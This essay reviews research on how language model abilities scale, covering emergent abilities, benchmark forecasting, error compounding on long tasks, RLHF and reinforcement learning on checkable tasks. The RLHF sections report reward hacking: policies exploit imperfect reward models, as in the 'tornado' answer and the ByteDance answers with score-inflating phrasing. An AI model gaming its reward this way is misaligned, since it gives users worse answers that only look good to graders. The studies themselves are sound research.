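Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, which means nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected published results from several families of models and plotted them against training compute. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then jumped. GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA did not until 68 billion. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing.

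The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and results on it bear on whether AI needs a new paradigm. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when shown one example first. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with about eight times the compute and without the major changes they had suggested.

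Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps can come from the researchers' choice of metric. If the correct answer to a problem is ten tokens long and a model's average loss on those tokens is L, the probability that the model produces the whole answer is e^(-10L).

| Average loss on the answer's tokens | Typical probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole answer |
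|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.50 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 8% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 29% |
| 0.0625 | 94% | 54% |

The loss halves from row to row. The middle column rises gradually, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. The same models would therefore show an emergent ability if scored only on complete answers, but steady progress if scored on correct tokens. Quanta Magazine reports that Schaeffer and his co-authors found this pattern in addition problems, where larger models got progressively more digits right. Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that bigger models perform better, but that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts."

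Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even at model sizes where scores were near chance. They also pointed out that many jumps occur on classification tasks, such as multiple-choice tests, where the lack of partial credit is at best an incomplete explanation. The metric could still matter there, because the probability of the right option can rise for a long time before it overtakes that of the most likely wrong one.

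The metric argument helps explain the jumps, but they still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the strict metric is often the one users care about. Wei and colleagues observed that developers can't tell at what scale the score will rise sharply just from knowing that the loss improves gradually.

### Forecasting the jumps

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) showed that some of these jumps are predictable. They collected the scores of 77 existing pretrained models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks and looked for the combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. One combination, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97%.

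Within each model family, this general score rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. That lends some support to Sam Altman's rule that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, at least over the range these models cover.

Ruan and his co-authors tested their method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. For two of them, they fitted curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 stronger models. For the other two, both arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute because too many of the 47 already scored nearly perfectly. Scores on all four tasks followed smooth S-shaped curves. The jumps had looked abrupt partly because earlier studies had only a few models spread over many orders of magnitude of scale. They also registered their formulas in advance, in May 2024, and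 the predictions held for newer models such as Llama-3.1 405B.

But these forecasts derive one score from others, so they show that abilities tend to rise together, not that compute alone predicts what a model can do. Forecasts from training compute were much worse, probably because the model families differ widely in how efficiently they use compute.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, address the harder case in which small models score almost nothing. They make a benchmark easier by degrees, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence its choice of each token. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that fail without it. More help also has much the same effect as more scale, so one formula can cover both:

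score = σ(b₁·C + b₂·H + b₃)

Here C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is the S-shaped function. The full version adds an adjustable floor and ceiling. The researchers fitted the formula to small models given various amounts of help, then set H to zero to forecast how a large model would perform alone.

Researchers used small models from Delphi, an open series built for scaling research, to forecast a larger model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The small models were trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, and the larger one with a thousand times as many. The forecast came within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%, whereas an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks in their main comparison, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

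These results mean that small models with scores near zero had been improving in ways the score did not show. But the Delphi forecast's average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when the researchers used only one training run for most sizes instead of three. Delphi was also the only one of the five families designed as a scaling series.

### When loss predicts scores, and when it doesn't

Lourie, Hu and Cho reached the most sceptical conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study in which Gadre and colleagues had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores worsened as the loss fell, alternately rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

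The 39% figure measures how often a simple forecast would have worked, not how often scaling works. The study counts a task as unpredictable even when scores on it rise, if they rise suddenly or noisily. The figure is therefore very useful to a developer planning a large run, but less informative about the return on that run.

Results also depend on the experimental setup. When Lourie and his co-authors measured the loss on code instead of web text, the ranking of two training datasets on a question-answering test reversed. Performance on another task was erratic in Gadre's experiments but scaled cleanly in a second group's, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. A third task seemed to show no trend in the second group's data because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

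*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they reach the same loss, even when their sizes, architectures or tokenizers differ. This holds even for capabilities that nobody could have forecast. So when the training data is fixed, a lower loss does bring a different level of ability, although its effect on a given task may be surprising.

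The condition about data limits what outsiders can learn from OpenAI's published losses. Microsoft's near-match with OpenAI on loss doesn't show that their models are equally capable, because the two companies presumably trained on different data. Later training complicates the comparison further, since instruction tuning and preference training can shift task scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute, as Zhang and colleagues note.

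Several 2026 studies support the two-step method when the recipe is fixed. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with about 12 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit matched the predicted curves for both its loss on correct answers and its benchmark score. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports low errors on all 14 benchmarks in predicting accuracy from several validation losses. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports more mixed results, since performance on some tasks levelled off or got worse with scale. S-shaped curves still predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.56%, and a neural network trained to make such forecasts reduced the error to 1.99%.

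### Fitting scores directly to compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the two-step method adds an avoidable source of error, because a mistake in predicting the loss carries over into the score. The team, at Apple, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted scores on 12 benchmarks directly to compute:

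-ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled where necessary so that guessing scores zero. Unlike the formula for pretraining loss, this one has no irreducible term, so accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows. In an invented example where Q starts at 5% and α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves -ln Q.

| Compute, relative to the start | Accuracy | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
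| 1 | 5% | – |
| 10 | 22% | 17 points |
| 100 | 47% | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 69% | 22 points |
| 10,000 | 83% | 14 points |
| 100,000 | 91% | 8 points |

Progress first speeds up and then slows down, even though the same law holds throughout. Someone who started tracking progress at 47% would see only diminishing returns and might conclude that scaling had stopped working.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to smaller runs and used it to predict the benchmark scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over the 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points.

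These forecasts are good, but they cover a much smaller step than the seventyfold one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Krajewski's team also fitted the law only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so it can't predict when a model will first be able to do a task. Their result is compatible with the 39% found by Lourie and his co-authors, because Krajewski's team chose a dozen popular benchmarks, used one training recipe and left out the range where scores are most erratic.

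### How small errors limit long tasks

Even an accurate benchmark forecast can understate what a better model is worth. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make this argument about tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. The length it completes half the time is therefore

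t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives about 69 steps at an accuracy of 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The more accurate model would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps, yet it could complete tasks ten times as long.

Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that if errors compound, a long enough answer will almost certainly contain one. The formula supports both his conclusion about what happens to a given model as the task grows and Sinha's about how far the limit moves when the model improves.

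Compute still has diminishing returns under this formula. When errors are rare, the length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Suppose each halving takes ten times the compute. The model then goes from 69 steps to 138, then to 276. Each tenfold increase adds more steps than the last, but compute grows much faster than length, so each extra step requires more and more compute. Whether the investment pays depends on how much more people will pay for longer tasks, which Sinha and colleagues acknowledge with an "if".

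In one test of how well models carry out long tasks, each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. Every turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and most were almost perfect on the first turn when they answered without written reasoning. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

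A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have lasted 69 turns, so first-turn accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on later turns. One likely reason is that the total starts at zero, so the first turn requires no real addition.

### Errors that cause more errors, and errors that can be fixed

The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors are independent by inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns and measuring accuracy at turn 100. The models made more new errors when the record contained more errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and it affected even models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show it, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

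So errors aren't independent, at least in models that answer directly. But self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early, because the measured length ends at the first mistake, and the record contains no earlier mistakes that could have caused it. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where mistakes are reversible, because one mistake makes the model more likely to make another when it should be recovering.

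A model that notices and fixes a share r of its errors gets further on average, because only (1 - p)(1 - r) of its steps end in a fatal error. The table gives the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing without one.

| Accuracy per step | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 14 | 69 |
| 99% | 69 | 138 | 693 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 1,386 | 6,931 |

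A model that learns to correct nine in ten of its errors can complete longer tasks, and the gain is the same as if it made a tenth as many errors. Sinha's experiments can't show how often models correct themselves, because their measure of task length gives no credit for it. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. This suggests that models need more than an instruction to correct their errors.

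The weakest assumption for real work may be that every step is equally hard. If 1% of steps require something a model can't do, the longest task it can complete half the time stays at about 69 steps, however reliable it becomes on the rest. Critics who believe that language models lack such an ability could accept the calculation and still expect long projects to fail.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers the leading models of 2025 could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy.

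| Model | Steps | Accuracy per step implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

A test of single steps could hardly distinguish these models. But the result is weaker evidence about pretraining, because written reasoning vastly increased the number of steps models could complete. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six when it answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. A sum is also much simpler than the software projects that METR, a research organisation, uses to measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

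### What a flat score can mean

When a benchmark score stops rising, the test itself may be the limit. Krajewski and colleagues note that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, so a rise from 90% to 93% closes three fifths of the remaining gap. A corrected or harder test would make that progress visible.

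The metric can also hide progress when scores are near zero or near 100%. Near zero, a model can get most of an answer right and still receive no credit. Researchers can check for this by measuring the model's loss on correct answers or by giving it hints. Near 100%, a tenfold drop in errors adds less than a percentage point, and researchers can check for hidden progress by making the task longer.

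If these finer measures are flat too, the model has probably stopped improving at the task, but the transformer may not be the cause. When Krajewski's team trained models only on C4, a collection of web text, scores in code and mathematics stayed at chance while scores on eight other benchmarks rose with compute. The same architecture learned both subjects when the training data included them. A plateau is evidence against transformers only if it persists after researchers change the training data. Even then, a larger model may end the plateau, as GPT-3's failure on Word in Context shows.

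## How far training on human feedback scales

RLHF in the strict sense, training against a reward model fitted to human preferences, reaches its limits much sooner than pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns directly from text, but in RLHF it learns from a reward model's imperfect predictions of human preferences. Training against the same reward model for long enough therefore tends to make the answers worse. A better reward model can delay this decline, so the returns to RLHF depend largely on how well reward models scale.

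### Optimizing against an imperfect judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to grade enough answers would have cost too much, so they replaced the human labelers with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

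They optimized with PPO, the reinforcement learning method used in InstructGPT, and with best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which also had a good gold score, 0.48. Of a hundred answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was almost four times that of "A sponge", but its gold score was -0.34.

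Single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. Gao and his co-authors plotted it against the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized model has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the optimized model's answers, the same log ratio that RLHF fines. For best-of-n it depends only on n and equals log n - (n - 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score fits

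best-of-n: R(d) = d(α - βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α - β log d)

α reflects how much true quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data for n up to 1,000, also predicted the results well for n up to 60,000.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α - 2βd, so the peak lies at

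d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α - β log d - β, which gives

d = exp(α/β - 1), with a gain of β·exp(α/β - 1)

In an invented example of best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. The last column shows what the gain would be if the proxy's errors did no damage.

| Answers per prompt | d | Gain in gold score | Gain if β were zero |
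|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.22 | 2.87 |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 1.14 | 3.24 |

Ten answers bring 72% of the largest possible gain. Increasing the number to 1,000 brings nearly all the rest, and going beyond that reduces the gain. Under a pretraining power law, marginal returns shrink but never become negative.

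Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the curve's shape. Random errors in the proxy give some answers high scores by luck, which slows improvement but, under simple assumptions, can't reverse it. The decline probably comes from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores even after the extra length stops helping.

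Some remedies don't eliminate overoptimization. In these experiments, penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

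These results come from GPT-3-era models and a gold model that stands in for people. The experiment leaves out a further source of error in real RLHF, where labelers may prefer answers that only appear to do what the labelers want.

### Raising the peak

A better reward model moves the peak to a larger d and a higher gain. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that α hardly depended on the size of the proxy reward model, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in β move the peak considerably. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36. Reducing β by a fifth, to 0.4, moves it to d = 4.5 with a gain of 1.79. But β fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so each further reduction of the same amount required multiplying the proxy's parameter count by roughly the same factor again.

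Replacing a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. The larger policy's answers were better to begin with but improved less.

More preference data helps, within limits. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. Anthropic found equally slow growth in an early fit to its own data. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a reward model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons was about 72% accurate, and accuracy rose with the logarithm of each. Under that formula, ten times the data adds at most about 3.5 percentage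 points, and ten times the parameters at most 1.6. Label noise may be part of the reason, since labelers often disagree.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how slowly the peak should rise with data. They treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws lies on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't lead to anything better than the best of those. Separately, a model that stays within a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The attainable gain therefore grows as

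√min(log M, K)

When data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons, M, to the fourth power. A developer with 300,000 comparisons would need about 8 × 10²¹. Developers can also use the formula to decide how far to optimize. K should grow in line with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

The theory is pessimistic in assuming that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair, since reward models are meant to generalize to new answers. Aouad and his co-authors therefore also trained real reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Their formula still explained 99.2% of the variance for the smallest proxy. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The experiments selected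 or reweighted existing answers without training a policy, and they used no human labels. Even so, the returns to preference data diminished much more steeply in these experiments than the returns to text do in pretraining.

Developers can get around part of this limit by working in rounds. After some training, they collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers, fit a new reward model and continue. If α and β stay the same and the distances from each round add up, k rounds increase the gain at a total distance d by β·d·log k. The highest attainable gain would then rise in proportion to the number of rounds. That seems too optimistic, because Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail for very short rounds, and a model that has already improved is harder to improve again. Still, the peak they measured applies to training with one reward model, and developers who keep paying for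 new labels can continue past it.

### The plateau at Zhipu

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, December 2024) examines how these limits play out in ordinary RLHF. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models with 9, 32 or 200 billion parameters. They varied the number of answers the policy generates for each training prompt, the amount of training data, and the sizes of the reward model and the policy. The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO. MATH is a set of competition problems, and MMLU is the broad knowledge test.

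| Training | MATH | MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 48.2 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9B reward model, 4 answers per prompt | 51.4 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 9B reward model, 16 answers per prompt | 52.8 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B reward model, 4 answers per prompt | 53.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 32B reward model, 16 answers per prompt | 53.3 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

Generating more answers per prompt helped most between one and four. Going from four to 16 raised the average score by 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. Switching to the larger reward model at four answers per prompt helped more, adding 1.2 points. Training on more prompts helped little after the early stages, even though the reward model's scores kept rising.

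Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. The gain also shrank as policies got larger when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the drop can't be explained entirely by reward models being smaller than the policies they train.

Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF doesn't scale as well as pretraining. Their results support this for the methods they used, but the average is a strange measure of training on human feedback because all five tests have definite answers, and for mathematics and code the reward model learned from labels of right and wrong instead of preferences. On AlignBench, a test of how well a model answers general requests in Chinese, the smaller reward model worked better, and scores fell significantly at 16 answers per prompt.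 The researchers suspect the larger reward model had fitted the noise in people's preferences.

The training method was also part of the problem. Using the same reward models to pick the best of several answers raised scores on the reasoning tests much more than PPO did. The policy could therefore write better answers and the reward model could identify them, but training didn't make the policy produce them reliably. Replacing PPO with GRPO, a simpler algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, barely changed the scores.

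### When more prompts hurt

The next spring, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a similarly disappointing result at ByteDance, with models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. Adding five million new prompts to the original one million didn't improve performance, which peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

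Their reward model compared each new answer with a reference, which was either a known solution or the best of several answers the model gave before RLHF. The reward model scored the new answer above the reference for about 90% of the new prompts. But when the researchers read the answers, many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and contained phrasing that inflated the score.

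So they kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, on which the model had learned less and had found fewer tricks. They also trained on code and mathematics first. Together these changes raised the large model's overall score on their harder test set from 34.0 to 35.4, and its score in human evaluations from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead made performance worse again.

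Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that good prompts are scarce. The experiment doesn't quite isolate quantity, though, because a larger share also lets in prompts on which the reward model is easier to fool. What it does show is that the damage depends on how the answers are graded:

| How the reward was determined | When test scores stopped improving |
|---|---|
| A program checked the answer | Not during the experiment |
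| A reward model compared it with a known solution | After about 2,800 steps |
| A reward model compared it with the best earlier answer, or scored it from preferences alone | After about 2,100 steps |

The same model and training method thus kept improving where the reward was reliable and got worse where it wasn't. This is good evidence that the reward model sets the limit, rather than the transformer or reinforcement learning itself. It also helps explain why developers turned to tasks with checkable answers, for which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) could extrapolate performance from the early stages of training.

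Reward errors hindered training, and so did the growing similarity of the model's answers. Reinforcement learning improves a model by comparing good answers with worse ones, so it has less to learn from when the answers are alike.

### Reward models trained on more data

If the reward model is the bottleneck, training it at a much larger scale could raise the limit. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this at Alibaba in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. The results depended on what the reward models were scoring.

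On tests with answers that look good but contain deliberate mistakes or don't address the question, the loss fell as a power law at every model size. This is encouraging because a policy that exploits a reward model learns to write such answers. On tests with a correct answer, as in mathematics and code, only the largest model improved consistently. On tests of subjective preferences, more data didn't help at any size.

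Wang and colleagues trace part of this last result to style. Reward models first learn to favour long answers. Early in training, one model judged 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer was better, but only 57% when the shorter one was. It relied less on length as training went on, while many of the people and models that supplied the test labels still favoured long answers. When the researchers corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but extra training data still brought no gain. Forum voters may also have different preferences from the people who labelled the tests, in which case no reward model could match both groups' preferences.

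Training on the forum votes first still helped when the model was later trained on ordinary preference data. With about 7,000 further comparisons, the largest model judged mathematics answers with 77.2% accuracy, compared with 69.9% without the forum votes. With 800,000, the figures were 83.0% and 79.4%. Millions of free votes can therefore replace many paid labels. Alibaba also reports gains of 4% to 8% on its own evaluations after using the method in its RLHF.

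A second approach starts without human preferences. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to tell whether two answers came from the same language model. They then used a small set of human rankings to train the models on what people like. The reward models' performance improved with compute along a power law, and RLHF with them raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. This gain is nearly four times the best that Hou and colleagues got with a reward model of similar size, though on different tests. Dou and Liu's method also has an advantage in this comparison because it scores each answer against a good reference answer, so the policy can partly learn from the references.

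These figures also cast some doubt on the idea that RLHF does less for larger models. Qwen2.5-32B gained 6.0 points and the smaller Llama model gained 9.0, but Qwen started higher, at 64.5%. Each model closed about 17% of the gap between its starting score and 100%, so Qwen may have gained fewer points only because it had less room to improve. The same could be true of Hou's result, but two models from different families aren't enough evidence to tell.

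### Judges that reason, and judges that replace people

Newer reward models are often language models that write out a verdict, and many reason first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether such judges train better policies, using creative writing, where no program can check the answer. A 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories and then labelled pairs of stories to train smaller judges. Some of these judges reasoned before choosing a story, and others gave only the verdict. During policy training, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, a judge picked one, and the policy became more likely to write stories like it.

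On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the verdict-only judge produced the better story-writing policy. When the judges and policy all had 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating from the gold model peaked at 961 with the verdict-only judge and at 803 with the reasoning judge. The policy trained with the reasoning judge then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had received no special training. Larger verdict-only judges helped even when they were already bigger than the policy.

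This doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to fool, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold model gave its verdicts without reasoning, which may have favoured judges like it. A smaller follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive. More generally, accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well a judge works in training, because the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers. A company that tracks only the accuracy of its reward models could see that accuracy rise steadily while its RLHF gets no better.

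Another model produced all the labels for these smaller judges, a practice known as AI feedback. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, the judging model follows written principles. Other developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular kind of task or a single prompt. Both make labels much cheaper, which removes the shortage, and a rubric can turn a vague question of quality into several easier ones. But a model that applies a rubric can still be wrong, and Shen and colleagues expect that a policy can exploit any reward model short of a perfect verifier, so AI feedback does not remove the peak.

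### Capability or behaviour?

ByteDance's system uses programs and known solutions to guide training wherever they exist, and learned preferences for other tasks, such as creative writing and role-play. Learned preferences are often the only option for these tasks, because nobody can write a program that decides whether a story is moving or an explanation suits a beginner.

We can infer little from a plateau here about how much a model knows or whether it can solve hard problems. MMLU scores fell slightly in Hou's experiments while the reward rose, and GPT-4's exam results had similarly hardly changed after RLHF. Shen and colleagues found that their RLHF did only about as well as sampling five answers from the model before RLHF and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. This suggests that it mostly made good answers more frequent and taught the model little. Critics are right that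 RLHF has diminishing returns, but this is weak evidence that language models as a whole have stopped improving.

The distinction between capability and behaviour doesn't hold when quality is a matter of judgement. Writing well and giving sound advice are capabilities, and a model can't learn them from a judge that fails to recognize them. Sam Altman was describing this kind of work when he admitted that models do much worse than people on very long tasks requiring good judgement. Better pretraining may help, since a stronger base model can become both a stronger judge and a stronger writer. But on the subjective tests in *WorldPM*, even a 72-billion-parameter judge did not improve with millions of extra votes.

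## How far reinforcement learning on checkable tasks scales

When a program checks the answers, there is no learned reward model to exploit, so reinforcement learning (RL) can continue well past the point where RLHF starts to make answers worse. In published experiments, scores on checkable tasks rise predictably with compute and then flatten at a level that depends on the model, the problems and the training method. It is harder to say how much further the leading companies can take RL, because they publish few of their curves and RL has only recently become a large part of the cost of training.

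### A curve with a ceiling

In October 2025 Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour). Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, because the method relies on some solutions scoring better than others.

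The researchers held back 1,000 problems and tracked the pass rate on them, which is the average share of attempts that succeed. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, and an S-shaped curve fitted it more reliably than a power law:

R = R0 + (A - R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on RL and R is the resulting pass rate. R0 is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

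| RL compute | Share of the total gain if B = 1 | Share of the total gain if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × Cmid | 9% | 1% |
| Cmid | 50% | 50% |
| 10 × Cmid | 91% | 99% |
| 100 × Cmid | 99% | 99.99% |

With B = 1, the first tenfold increase in compute after Cmid brings 41% of the total gain, and the next brings only 8%. The researchers' best recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2 in one set of runs.

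Well beyond Cmid, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^(-B), so the late part of the curve is also a power law. If B is 1, doubling the compute halves that distance. In pretraining, Liu and Gore estimate that halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. Pass rate and loss are different quantities, but the comparison helps explain why the height of the ceiling matters so much in RL. A run covers most of the distance within one or two tenfold increases in compute, and after that more compute barely improves the pass rate unless something raises the ceiling.

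Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a ScaleRL run and predicting the pass rate over the next 50,000. The actual pass rate followed the prediction closely. They repeated the test with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that activates only part of its network for each token. A fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the pass rate up to 45,000. Scores on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, also rose steadily during training.

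These are short extrapolations. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, whereas the main ScaleRL forecast covers one doubling of compute. A doubling changes little near a ceiling. With B = 1, going from 10 to 20 times Cmid moves a model from 91% to 95% of its total gain, and many smooth curves would predict that about equally well. The result shows that a long RL run can be stable and predictable, but it is weaker evidence of what a hundred times the compute would bring.

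### What moves the ceiling

The clearest example of raising the ceiling comes from reducing rounding error. One set of machines writes the solutions and another updates the model. They run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Training weights each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, so small mismatches distort the updates. To reduce the rounding error, the researchers calculated the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers on both sets of machines, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Fitted ceilings varied by only about 0.02 across three repeated ScaleRL runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

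Without the fix, a developer would have seen a plateau at 0.52 and might have blamed reinforcement learning itself. Dario Amodei had described such false plateaus.

But the improvement from 0.52 to 0.61 came from adding the fix to a basic recipe. When the researchers removed components one at a time from the complete ScaleRL recipe, including the precision fix, the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling hardly changed, apparently because the other components made up for the missing one. The removals mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. On Scout, however, the fix still helped.

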